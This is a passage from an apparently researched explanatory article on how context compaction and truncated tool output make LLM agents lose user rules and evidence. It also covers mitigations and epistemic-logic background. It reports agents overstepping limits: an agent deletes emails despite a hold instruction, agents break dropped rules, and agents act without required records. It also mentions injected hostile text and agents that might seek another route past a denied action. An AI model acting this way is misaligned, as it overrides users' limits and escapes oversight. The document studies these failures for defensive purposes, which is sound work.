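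Chen also tested whether the violations came from the missing rule or from the history being long or shortened. GLM-5.1 broke no rules when given an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. When given a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule in 60 per cent of episodes. The rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

In another test, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives violation rates on the five organisation-specific tasks, with 15 episodes in each cell.

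| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record in the main test evidently came from its summaries, because it broke the rule in about half the episodes when it had to act on a summary by DeepSeek or Claude. The choice of summary writer made a larger difference than the choice of acting model, which matters for developers who save money by having a cheaper model write the summaries. But with DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate still varied from 33 to 93 per cent depending on which model acted, so Chen goes a little too far in concluding that violations depend on the model that writes the summary and not on the model that acts.

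Neither the 30 per cent nor Wang and colleagues' 17 per cent is a general rate. Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries and always followed compaction with a request that the rule forbade. In a separate test, tightening the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88 to 23 per cent. Repeated compaction also raised the violation rate, which was 78 per cent after four rounds. Chen also found that hostile text in the material an agent reads can worsen the loss.

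### Why task scores hold up

Despite losses like these, agents often score about as well on long tasks. Salle and colleagues ran coding and research tasks in OpenCode and forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting. On PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate research papers, an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored about 0.60 at the higher thresholds but 0.38 at the lowest.

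The agents could recover their work from disk, but not the rules they had been given. In ProgramBench, another of the benchmarks, the agent gets a program that it can run but not read, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The task prompt forbids it to copy the program, use the internet or submit anything other than an original implementation. The first summary in a run left out an average of 0.92 of these three rules. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

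Although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a rule against copying, but it needs that rule to continue in a permitted way.

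They also examined 44 real sessions from SWE-chat, a dataset of conversations between programmers and coding agents. Before compaction, the users had stated 269 constraints that still applied. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them, far more than in CONPACT. Differences between the settings probably explain much of this gap. In each SWE-chat session, the user was directing a single piece of work, and over a third of the constraints described features to build, which a summary of the work would naturally include. In CONPACT, the rule appeared once, at the start, and was usually unrelated to what followed.

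The losses in SWE-chat were also uneven. Summaries dropped only 6 per cent of the feature requirements, but 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The last two groups are fairly small, but the same contrast appeared with a second judging model, which put the overall loss at 24.5 per cent instead of 19.

It is less clear how often the loss led to a broken rule. On ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues checked each rule after each compaction, excluding runs where the agent had broken a rule before the first compaction. Agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 per cent) when the summary had dropped it, and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 per cent) when the summary had kept it. In SWE-chat, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29 per cent) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19 per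 cent). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both datasets, but either difference could easily be chance, and the researchers don't claim that dropping the rules caused the violations. For Claude Opus 4.6, compaction can't be the main cause, because in 10 of the 12 ProgramBench runs where it broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction.

This is compatible with Chen's much larger effect, because Chen's scenarios always end with a request that the missing rule would have prohibited. In ordinary work, such a request may never come, and half of the dropped SWE-chat constraints never became relevant again. But a developer can't count on that when the rule concerns something irreversible.

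### Keeping the rule out of the summary

The simplest remedy is a firmer instruction to keep the rules. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every constraint that should govern later responses. On the chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3 to 24.8 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 per cent for Qwen3, another open-weight model, but both models still lost most of the rules.

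Keeping the rule away from the summariser works better. Many harnesses have a system message, a block of instructions that the operator sets and compaction leaves unchanged. Chen delivered the same rules in different ways and then compacted the history. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message. They rose by 50 percentage points when it was an instruction from the user, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool.

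But a system message can only include instructions the operator knew in advance, and Yue's instruction came in the chat. A rule protected from summarisation can also lose its effect as the context grows. The coding agent stopped running its tests while the instruction was still at the top of its context. Chen's histories were too short to test this properly.

Users can protect their instructions in a similar way by keeping them in files. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, advises people to put lasting rules in the agent's instruction and memory files, which survive compaction. solomonneas.dev's *Compaction & Context Tuning* describes a setting that re-inserts chosen sections of an instruction file after every compaction. Before Yue's incident, documentation from OpenClaw (2026) described an automatic step that lets the agent save notes to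 disk just before compaction. That step protects a rule only if the model identifies it as worth saving, and a summariser can fail at the same judgment. Yue's agent wrote her rule into its memory file only after she had stopped the agent.

Wang and colleagues automated the job with a separate small model, which they call an extractor. It reads each user message as it arrives and adds any standing instructions to a list. After compaction, the harness puts this list after the summary. The list contained between 90 and 95 per cent of the instructions, depending on the type of history, and compliance rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. The extractor has an easier task than the summariser because it reads one message at a time and looks only for standing instructions.

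It did worst on rules about actions, catching 88 per cent of them on average and 83 per cent in chats. These are the rules most like Yue's. It is prompted to record an instruction only if it would clearly still apply to an unrelated request several turns later, and to discard uncertain cases. "Don't action until I tell you to" might fail that test, since it can be read as part of a single inbox task. A looser test would catch more rules of this kind, but it would also record more instructions that were never meant to last.

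Chen's version, called Constraint Pinning, inserts the exact wording of the rule after every compaction. It brought violations back to zero for all seven models and took about 47 tokens. It also didn't make the agents overcautious. With the pinned rule, they completed 99 per cent of permitted requests, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was in the full history. The method needs a quotable rule, so it can't protect an expectation the user never stated.

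A stored rule also has to end at some point. Yue's instruction was meant to hold only until she gave approval. The extractor, as Wang and colleagues describe it, adds new rules and filters out duplicates, but has no step for removing a rule the user has withdrawn. An agent could then receive both the old ban and a recent approval and would have to work out which applies. Chen points to the related problem that the model can't verify from the text alone that a message in the context announcing a rule change came from someone entitled to make it. Chen concludes that such changes need a trusted channel outside the text.

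An agent may not follow a rule even when the rule is current, correctly worded and in the right place. In 13 inbox sessions, deletions occurred after a reminder.

### Checking the action instead

A permission check doesn't depend on what the model has in its context. The harness either holds a tool call until a person approves it or blocks it if it breaks a fixed rule. In the simulated inbox, deletions went through without any such check. If the harness had required the user's approval, the agent would have had to ask for permission even with the rule missing, and no emails would have been lost. VelvetShark's guide uses the phrase "prompts aren't enforcement" to make the same point about OpenClaw.

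Some of Chen's rules would be easy to enforce this way. ConstraintRot's grading program already inspects tool calls to find recipients outside the company's domain and purchases above the limit. A harness could run the same check before carrying out the call.

A program can't easily check other rules, such as working through the steps in order or keeping a change as small as possible, because no single action clearly shows whether the agent followed them. In SWE-chat, instructions about how to work were among those that summaries dropped most often. General-purpose tools also make rules harder to enforce. Yue's agent trashed emails by running terminal commands, so a check attached to a "delete email" button would have missed them. The harness would have had to recognise what each command did or ask about every one, and a person who has to approve hundreds of commands may soon stop reading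 them.

Someone also has to turn the instruction into a check before it is needed. Yue typed hers as a sentence in a chat, and a harness with no approval setting for email wouldn't have enforced it. A check that only returns "denied" doesn't restore the missing rule to the agent's context. Unless the message gives the reason, the agent may mistake the refusal for a technical fault and try another route to the same result.

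## What happens when a tool's output is cut before the agent sees it?

Truncation can keep part of a tool's result from ever reaching the model, whereas compaction removes text the model has already had a chance to use. The simplest form of truncation keeps the first few thousand characters and drops the rest.

### How a fixed-length cut treats structured data

Tools often return results in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields and lists inside matching brackets. Suppose a monitoring tool returns one list of last night's backups and another of current alerts:

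```
{"backups":[{"host":"a1","ok":true},
{"host":"a2","ok":true},
{"host":"a3","ok":true}],
"alerts":[{"host":"a2","disk":"failing"}]}
```

Without the line breaks, this comes to 127 characters. If the harness keeps only the first 80, the model receives:

```
{"backups":[{"host":"a1","ok":true},
{"host":"a2","ok":true},
{"host":"a3","ok":tr
```

The harness has kept 63 per cent of the text, including two of the three backup records in full, but the only alert is gone. The model can see that host a2's backup succeeded, but not that its disk is failing. The cut also leaves brackets unclosed, so a program that expects valid JSON will reject the whole text, including the two intact records.

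If the tool listed the alerts first, the agent would still see the alert and one complete backup record after the same cut. A tool normally returns its fields in the same order, so a fixed-length cut tends to remove the same kind of information from every long result.

### Lost results in a nearly empty window

In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) measured this loss in their own agent, which diagnoses faults from kernel traces, or detailed records of an operating system's activity. The researchers inject a fault, and the agent has to name the responsible container, the isolated environment in which a program runs.

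Across 720 runs, the tools produced 11,189 results. The harness limited each result to 6,000 characters, which cut 3,827 of them, or 34 per cent, and left every cut result as invalid JSON. The limit applied however much room the context had left, and the largest prompt in any run was about 23,000 tokens, or 5.75 per cent of the 400,000-token window.

The tool's results included two lists of containers, one early in the text and one late. In 742 calls where the results were cut, the early list reached the model 99.3 per cent of the time and the late list 4.7 per cent. The early list covered processes that started during the trace. Only the late list showed containers that were already running.

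The agent's accuracy showed the same split. On two test applications, it scored between 40 and 55 out of 60 when the fault started a new process, and between 0 and 24 out of 60 when the fault was in a container already running. The researchers had previously blamed this gap on the limits of kernel traces. The delivery figures suggest that their harness contributed, but can't show how much. A better score after the repair wouldn't show how much either, because the researchers added two new analysis tools at the same time.

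The loss could be measured because the transcripts stored both the full results and the delivered text. A log of the delivered text alone would have hidden it. A test passed 864 recorded results through the original cut and through a repaired one that removes whole records and keeps every field. The original cut broke every result over the limit, and the repaired one broke none. The original cut broke half of the process listings but only 1 per cent of the short summaries. Only 2.5 per cent of all calls in this sample were affected, far fewer than in the 720 runs, so a casual check could easily miss the defect.

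One tool result from a real deployment with 21 containers was 33,370 characters long. After the original cut, the agent received 30 of the 118 records in the result's earlier list and none of the 128 in its later list, where the faulty service appeared.

Sehgal and colleagues also read the code of seven agent frameworks. Two cut tool results by position. Langchain-core keeps the first 500 characters, and smolagents deletes the middle of any result over 20,000 characters. Three don't cut tool results at all, so the context fills up. Only one has a tool that cuts by whole lines and gives the model a notice of the cut.

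### More work for the same answers

To isolate the cut's effect, Sehgal and colleagues put it back into the repaired harness and left the agent, model, tools and tasks unchanged. They wrote down their predictions before each round. The table shows the results for faults in which the culprit started during the trace. All figures except the correct answers are medians per run. The last column is the number of findings the agent recorded divided by the number of computations it ran.

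| Configuration | Correct | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Findings per computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired harness | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Original cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Cut, with fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Reverse order, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 |

With the original cut, the agent lost about 40 per cent of its tool results and still identified the culprit every time. However, it made 28 per cent more tool calls and ran nearly twice as many computations to reach the same 11 findings. The paper's headline figure, a 43 per cent rise in tool calls, comes from the version with reversed fields, which the researchers created as a test.

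The reversal was expected to lower accuracy, because it moved the culprit's list to the end of the text, where the cut would delete it. The culprit was indeed missing from every listing the model received, but the agent still named it in all 15 runs. The culprit was the busiest process in the trace, with 14 per cent of all kernel events, so it appeared in the first rows of every sorted table the agent made.

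Sehgal and colleagues concluded that cutting a tool's output causes wrong answers only when the agent has no other way to get the evidence. This is plausible, but they formed the rule after seeing the results. Testing it requires cases where the culprit is less conspicuous and appears only in the deleted field. Three early attempts failed because the repaired agent couldn't solve the cases either, so its results couldn't serve as a baseline.

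They then tried the trace from the real deployment, and the agent named the right service in three of six runs with the repaired harness and in none of five with the cut. The difference is in the expected direction, but if the cut had no effect, all three successes would still fall in the repaired group by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The researchers consider it an open question whether the cut caused the original accuracy gap. All of this evidence comes from one harness, one model and one kind of task.

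### What agents do after a truncation notice

Some harnesses add a notice when they cut a tool result. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, searched 600 published runs of coding agents for such notices and found 518 among 56,164 tool results, or 0.92 per cent. Most results were short, with medians between 118 and 286 tokens depending on the agent. But 367 of the 600 runs contained at least one notice. The dataset also excludes runs that reached their step limit, which could well include agents stuck rereading a long log.

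In 468 cases, the notice included advice on recovering the missing text, such as searching for something more specific. The agent's next action narrowed the query in 76.9 per cent of these cases, compared with 44.0 per cent of the other 50, where the notice only marked the text as cut. No agent repeated the identical command after either kind of notice.

Advice on recovering the missing output takes only about a line, so it seems worth including. The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, though, because the two kinds of notice may have appeared with different tools or in different situations. The runs also don't show whether the narrower query found what was missing.

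### Acting without a required record

An agent should not take an action that depends on a fact it can't find. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents hold back in such cases, using tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent must first confirm that the charge is a duplicate and eligible for a refund. In each of 43 tasks, they made one decisive record unavailable and left the instructions and tools unchanged.

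Withholding the record reduced how often the agents acted by 37 to 45 percentage points, but the three models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, still acted in 46.5 to 53.5 per cent of the episodes. In 65 of the 66 episodes where they acted, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record. This doesn't prove that they requested that exact record, or that they had learned it was missing before they acted.

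A warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety made little difference. The number of tasks in which the agent acted fell from 23 to 21 for both DeepSeek and Qwen and stayed at 20 for GLM. It fell much further, to 6 for DeepSeek and Qwen and 10 for GLM, when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. This is surprising, because the claim seems to give the agent a reason to proceed. The claim may draw the model's attention to the missing record by mentioning it.

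Lin and colleagues withheld a whole record, so their rates may not apply when only part of a result is missing. Stronger models also act too early, even when all the evidence is available. In 38.8 per cent of the benchmark's ordinary single-action episodes where Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code tried to act, it made its first attempt before completing the required checks.

### Cutting by whole records

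The simplest repair is to remove complete records and keep some from every list. With the same 80-character limit, the monitoring tool's result could become:

```
{"backups":[{"host":"a1","ok":true}],
"alerts":[{"host":"a2","disk":"failing"}]}
```

This version is 79 characters long without the line break. It is valid JSON and includes the alert, but it looks complete, as if the company had only one backup. The broken version ended in the middle of a word, which might have shown the model that something was missing. A harness that shortens output this way needs to mark what it left out. A field recording the two omitted backups would take another 20 characters, so the harness has to reserve room for it.

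Cutting whole records can also remove the one the agent needs. If a list has 128 entries and the harness delivers 30, that record may be among the 98 it leaves out.

### Marking what is missing

Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes a research assistant for a historical archive whose search tool returned at most 20 documents. For 1920, it reported "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. Another tool reported searching a document's full text but had stopped after a million characters. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases like these, in which a call appears to succeed but returns incomplete information, and nothing adequately discloses the gap. A second model that checks the agent's answer against the same output can't detect the error either.

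Jeffries gave three models the same tool results in either the original wording or a fuller version. When the output showed how many documents matched and how many were left out, the share of answers that made unsupported claims about totals fell from 62 per cent to zero. When it showed how much of a document the tool had searched, the share that made unsupported claims about coverage fell from 100 to 8 per cent. Some of the new wording also included instructions for handling the missing information, so the disclosure may not account for all of the improvement.

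The form of the notice matters too. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to take irreversible actions, such as cancelling a named customer's flight, when two records matched the description. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent acted, for up to 36 earlier models and three of the newest (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra).

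| What the search returned | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One record, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Better reasoning can't help an agent when nothing signals that a second record exists. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every permitted query returns the same text whether one record matches or two, an agent is equally likely to act before asking in both cases. In a simulated shop, they added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the first. When the lookup returned the added customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations.

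The vague note stopped the newest models most of the time, but it stopped them just as often when only one record matched and the action would have been correct. An exact count avoids this because it shows whether more than one record matched. Mentioning the limit only in the tool's description worked less well than putting a note in the result, and the newest models still acted in 38 to 81 per cent of runs.

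### Asking for the next page

Many tools split long results into pages and let the agent request the next one. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) looked for such requests in the logs of a program that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers. Long results were common. For example, 28 per cent of requests for the code changes in a proposed update returned more than 8,000 tokens. But the logs contained no requests for a second page, and the agents carried on after receiving a shortened result.

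Petrova and colleagues found this in a single deployment and didn't confirm it elsewhere. The newest models may behave differently. When Zhao and colleagues' search returned one record but gave a count of two, these models fetched the second record in every run. But that took only one more short query, and reading many pages of code changes is much more work.

If agents often read only the first page, the harness has to choose its contents well. Petrova and colleagues sorted lists of files by how well their names matched the task. Across 100 tasks, the right file came first at least 70 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent, but the accuracy of the five models changed by less than 3 percentage points. They conclude that the right file needs to be on the first page but not necessarily at the top.

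### Saving the full result

A harness can also save the full result to a file, as OpenDev does, and give the model a preview or an index. OpenDev adds a hint on how to recover the rest, and Bui says it adapts this hint to what each agent can do. OpenDev's length limit for tool results also applies when the agent reads the file back, so the agent may have to read it in several parts.

Agents don't always use what the harness saves. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, gave four models a tool for retrieving old results that the harness had cleared from their context. In 36 of the 64 combinations of model, benchmark and settings, no agent called it. The average success rate was only 0.36 percentage points lower with the tool than when the results were cleared for good. The model had already received these results once, so it may have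 needed them less than results it had never read.

Saving a new result to a file can lower an agent's accuracy even when the agent could easily open the file. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026), agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions with a chemistry simulator. The harness either put the simulator's report into the context or saved it to a file and gave the agent a table of contents. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 never opened the saved report in 42 to 60 per cent of runs, compared with about 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

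The GPT models often answered from a second file that they had told the simulator to write. It contained the same values with more digits, and the models often cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751, but the agent read 2.75065 in its own file and chose 2.750. When Zhang and colleagues continued the same simulations with either the report in context or the saved file, GPT-5.2 answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly with the report and 61.8 per cent with the file.

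Telling the models to round correctly didn't help, but when they were told that the report was the authoritative source, they opened it in nearly every run, and GPT-5.2 regained the accuracy it had with the report in context. Putting the report into the context whenever it was under 100,000 characters worked about as well for GPT-5.2, and a harness can do that without being told which file matters. The 33,370-character listing in the kernel-trace study is about a third of that length.

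## What may one agent assume that another still knows?

Suppose agent A tells agent B that a software release is on hold, and B acknowledges the message. An hour later, A may plan its work assuming that B still has this information. But B's harness may have compacted B's history in the meantime, and A may have received no sign of it.

Computer scientists have studied questions like this since the 1980s, originally for networks of computers that exchange messages. Their theory defines what it means for one machine to know something, including something about what another machine knows. It also shows which of A's conclusions depend on B never forgetting anything.

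### A definition of knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, start from all the ways a system could behave. A run is one complete possible course of events, and a point is a moment in a run. At each point, every agent has a local state, which is all the information available to it at that moment. Write sᵢ(r, t) for agent i's local state at time t in run r, and Kᵢp for "agent i knows p". The definition is:

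Kᵢp holds at (r, t) if p is true at every point (r′, t′) where sᵢ(r′, t′) = sᵢ(r, t)

An agent knows p if p is true in every situation consistent with its local state. For example, an agent that has received only the start of a test report doesn't know that all the tests passed, even if they did.

An agent can believe something false, but anything it knows must be true, because the actual situation is always one of those consistent with its local state. Knowledge also depends on what else could have happened. When B reads "the release is on hold", B knows this only if A never sends that message without a hold in place.

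*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) describes this as an external notion of knowledge. The person analysing the system ascribes knowledge to the agents, which need not work out what they know or be able to answer questions about it.

The analyst also chooses what counts as the local state. Halpern and Moses discuss several options, including an agent's complete history and the current contents of its memory. The complete history gives an agent the most knowledge because it distinguishes the most situations. For an agent built on a language model, the analyst can therefore reach different conclusions about what the agent knows by using the transcript on disk or the context of the current call. The context is the better choice for determining what B can act on now.

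### Perfect recall

The definition allows an agent to lose knowledge, since its local state may no longer include what it included a moment ago. Perfect recall is the assumption that this never happens. More exactly, an agent has perfect recall if, whenever its local state is the same at two points, the sequence of local states it has passed through so far is also the same at both, ignoring immediate repetitions.

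Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, give an equivalent condition for perfect recall. If an agent can't rule out some other run now, it couldn't rule that run out at any earlier time either. So once an agent with perfect recall rules out a run, it never considers that run possible again.

It follows that a known fact stays known if, once true, it always stays true. Suppose the hold stays in place once it begins, and B learned of it at 9:00. Consider any situation that B can't distinguish from the actual one at noon. By perfect recall, the run containing that situation also contains a point, no later than the situation itself, that B couldn't distinguish from the actual situation at 9:00. B knew of the hold at 9:00, so the hold was in place at that point and must also be in place in the situation being considered. This is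 true of every situation B can't rule out at noon, so B still knows of the hold.

The proviso is needed because some facts stop being true. An agent that knows the time is 9:00 won't know this at 10:00. An agent's knowledge of its own ignorance can also end this way. For example, B may know that it hasn't yet learned the test results, but this stops being true once it learns them.

Perfect recall also requires an agent to have at least as many possible local states as there are histories to tell apart, and in general the number of histories has no upper limit. A context window of fixed length allows only finitely many contexts, so an agent confined to one can't have perfect recall if its tasks can be arbitrarily long. Fagin and colleagues regard the assumption of perfect recall as typically unreasonable over long periods but often convenient over short ones. The assumption fits an agent like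 Codex fairly well until the first compaction. An agent with perfect recall may still not have seen everything, because text that the harness cut from a tool result never entered its local state.

Logicians still often assume perfect recall in work on teams. For example, *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) studies what agents can infer from one another's actions when they remember every past observation.

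### The release on hold

Let p stand for "the release is on hold", and suppose the hold lasts for the whole example. Agent A announces a hold only if there is one, and agent B acknowledges the message only after the message has entered B's context. Once A receives the acknowledgement, it believes that B knows p and doesn't reconsider that belief.

| Moment | Does B know p? | Does A know that B knows p? | A's belief that B knows p |
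|---|---|---|---|
| A has sent the message, but B hasn't received it | No | No | None yet |
| B has received it and sent an acknowledgement | Yes | No | None yet |
| A has received the acknowledgement | Yes | Only if B can't forget | True |
| B's harness has compacted the message away | No | No | False |

Suppose B's history consists of the hold message and 40 messages about tests, and the harness replaces it with "All tests pass. Next step: publish the release." The same 40 messages without the hold could have produced the same summary, so B can no longer tell from its context which history occurred. Since one of those histories has no hold, B no longer knows p. Halpern and Moses pointed out in 1990 that a processor can "forget" in this way if two different message histories lead it to the same state.

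B can keep the knowledge without keeping the original words. If the summary says "waiting for approval to publish", and only a hold could have led to that phrase, B still knows p.

A receives nothing between the third and fourth rows, so, leaving clocks aside, its local state is the same in both. What A knows depends only on its local state, so A knows the same things in both rows. In the fourth row B doesn't know p, and A can't know something false, so A doesn't know that B knows p. A therefore didn't know this in the third row either, although B did know p then. The possibility of a silent compaction is enough to prevent A from knowing that B knows p. A clock would help only if A also knew of a period during which B's harness couldn't compact.

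After receiving B's acknowledgement, A knows that B knew p when B sent the acknowledgement. Later compaction can't make this false, because it is a fact about the past. An automatic delivery receipt shows only that the message reached B's harness, which may have cut it before the next model call. Even a reply from B's model supports A's inference only if B follows the rule about acknowledgements. A conventional program can guarantee this, but a language model might answer "understood" to a batch of messages after the harness has truncated one of them.

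If no agent could forget, A could assume for much longer that B still knows something. Fagin and colleagues consider systems where agents interact only by sending messages, there is no limit on how long a message can take, and each agent's history never shrinks. They prove that if A knows that B knows p, B can lose that knowledge only after a chain of messages that starts with A. Suppose A has promised to ask B before lifting the hold. B then knows the hold is in place at least until B answers such a request, which only A can send.

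The proof uses a hypothetical run in which A does nothing more and B goes through the same events as in the actual run. If no chain of messages leads from A to B, such a run is possible, and A can't distinguish it from the present. A knows that B knows p, so B must know p in the hypothetical run. B has the same local state in both runs, so B still knows p in the actual run.

A can therefore assume that B still knows p as long as A sends no messages. An agent team that allows compaction doesn't have this guarantee, because B can lose p without any message from A.

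### Common knowledge and the coordinated attack

Some joint actions require common knowledge, which is stronger than A knowing what B knows. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Halpern and Moses illustrate the difference with a puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that at least one child is muddy, but as far as Alice knows, her own forehead could be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. Their father then announces to them both that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no. Alice can now infer that she is muddy, because if her forehead were clean, Bob would have answered yes. Neither child learned anything new about the mud from the announcement,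 but each learned that the other knew at least one of them was muddy. Telling each child privately would have been useless.

Agents in separate places have no equivalent of a public announcement and have to rely on messages. The coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in the 1970s, shows how limiting this is. Two generals camp on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at the same time, they win, but if only one attacks, he loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

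General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A doesn't know whether it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B then doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it, so A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement. Each acknowledgement requires another, even if the messenger gets through every time.

Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough, and let k be the smallest such number. k can't be zero, because B would then know nothing of the plan. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it had been lost. The generals always attack together, so the other general would attack without having received it. Then k − 1 messages would be enough, which contradicts k being the smallest such number.

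Halpern and Moses prove that whenever generals following a correct plan attack, the attack is common knowledge between them. They also prove that messages sent over an unreliable channel can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them. The generals have no plan to attack unless messages get through, so they never attack. Common knowledge requires every level of "A knows that B knows", but each delivered message adds at most one level, and any exchange contains finitely many messages.

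Guaranteed delivery doesn't solve the problem if the delivery time is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds. The sender has to wait ε seconds to be sure the receiver has the message. The receiver can't tell when that wait began, and each further round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds. A shared clock solves this if the message includes the time it was sent, because both sides then know it will arrive within ε seconds of that time.

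Most work doesn't need such strict coordination. Generals who accept a small risk can make a joint attack highly probable if enough of their messages are likely to arrive. The hold on the release requires even less coordination. B has to know p when it decides whether to publish, but A and B don't need common knowledge of the hold.

Philosophers have also objected that agents with limited resources could never attain infinitely many levels of knowledge. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) defends a weaker notion of common knowledge that goes back to David Lewis, in which some shared circumstance gives everyone a reason to believe a proposition p, a reason to believe that the others have such a reason, and so on. Someone can have a reason to believe p even if p is false.

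Lewis's account better describes what A has after the acknowledgement. A has a reason to believe that B is still aware of the hold, but that reason gets weaker the longer ago B replied and the more often B's harness compacts its context. Forgetting is a problem for Lewis's account too, because it requires everyone to have a reason to believe that the shared circumstance exists, and an agent whose context no longer mentions it may have none.

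### Lost messages and lost memory

The generals' problem and the release example need different fixes. The generals remember everything but fail because of the channel, whereas B fails because of its memory even though the channel works perfectly.

A sender can deal with lost messages by repeating each one until an acknowledgement arrives. According to Halpern and Moses, network designers usually reason that the sender can then discard the data and move on. But a receiver that forgets may lose the information after the sender has stopped repeating it. More acknowledgements wouldn't help, since they would show only that the receiver had the information at earlier times.

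Shortly before B might publish, A has to tell B again that the release is on hold. Asking B "Is the release still on hold?" may remind B, because the question mentions the hold. For the same reason, a correct answer doesn't show that B knew about the hold before A asked.

Common knowledge requires every member of a team to know the fact, so when one agent forgets it, the whole team loses that common knowledge. The exception is information that no member can lose. Halpern and Moses note that computers can have common knowledge of whatever the designers give each of them before it joins the system. A system message that every harness inserts into every call has the same effect for a team of agents, provided that it is present in every possible run. The designers couldn't have put the hold in that message, because the hold began after the agents had started work. A harness could achieve something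 similar by inserting the current contents of a shared status file before every call, although the agents might then briefly have different versions of the file.

### Forgetting one's own actions

An agent can also lose track of its own actions. In game theory, a player has perfect recall if it never forgets what it did, never forgets what it knew, and can always tell past, present and future apart (Schlegel and Sun, 2025, *Conditional Recall*). A player that can't tell whether it has already taken an action is called absent-minded.

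The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver on a motorway has to take the second exit to get home, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, with a payoff of 0, and passing both leads to a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and at each one the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one.

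He can't follow the plan "pass the first exit and take the second", because he would have to act differently in two situations that look identical to him. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability q at each exit, his expected result is:

4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at q = 2/3. With one bit of memory to record that he had passed an exit, he would get 4 every time.

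Piccione and Rubinstein use the example to show that an absent-minded person's plan can conflict with his later reasoning. Suppose the driver considers only the two fixed plans and chooses to always continue. When he reaches an exit, he may think it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving then seems to be worth 2 on average and continuing only 1, so he wants to change his mind. But if he reasons this way at every exit, he leaves at the first one and gets 0.

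The random plan avoids this if the driver treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so any exit he comes to is the first with probability 3/5. Leaving is worth 4 × 2/5 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average from the first exit and 1 from the second, so its expected value is 2 × 3/5 + 1 × 2/5 = 1.6. He therefore has no reason to change the plan. Economists have disagreed about whether he should reason this way.

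Compaction can put an agent in the same position as the driver. Suppose its summary records that a customer is due a refund but not whether the agent has issued it. If the same summary could result whether or not the agent has paid, the agent can't ensure that it pays exactly once, however well it reasons from the summary. The agent that kept fetching the same drug trials had a milder version of this problem. Randomising would be a poor solution for refunds, but the agent can avoid the problem by checking the payment records before it pays.

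### What a vector clock shows

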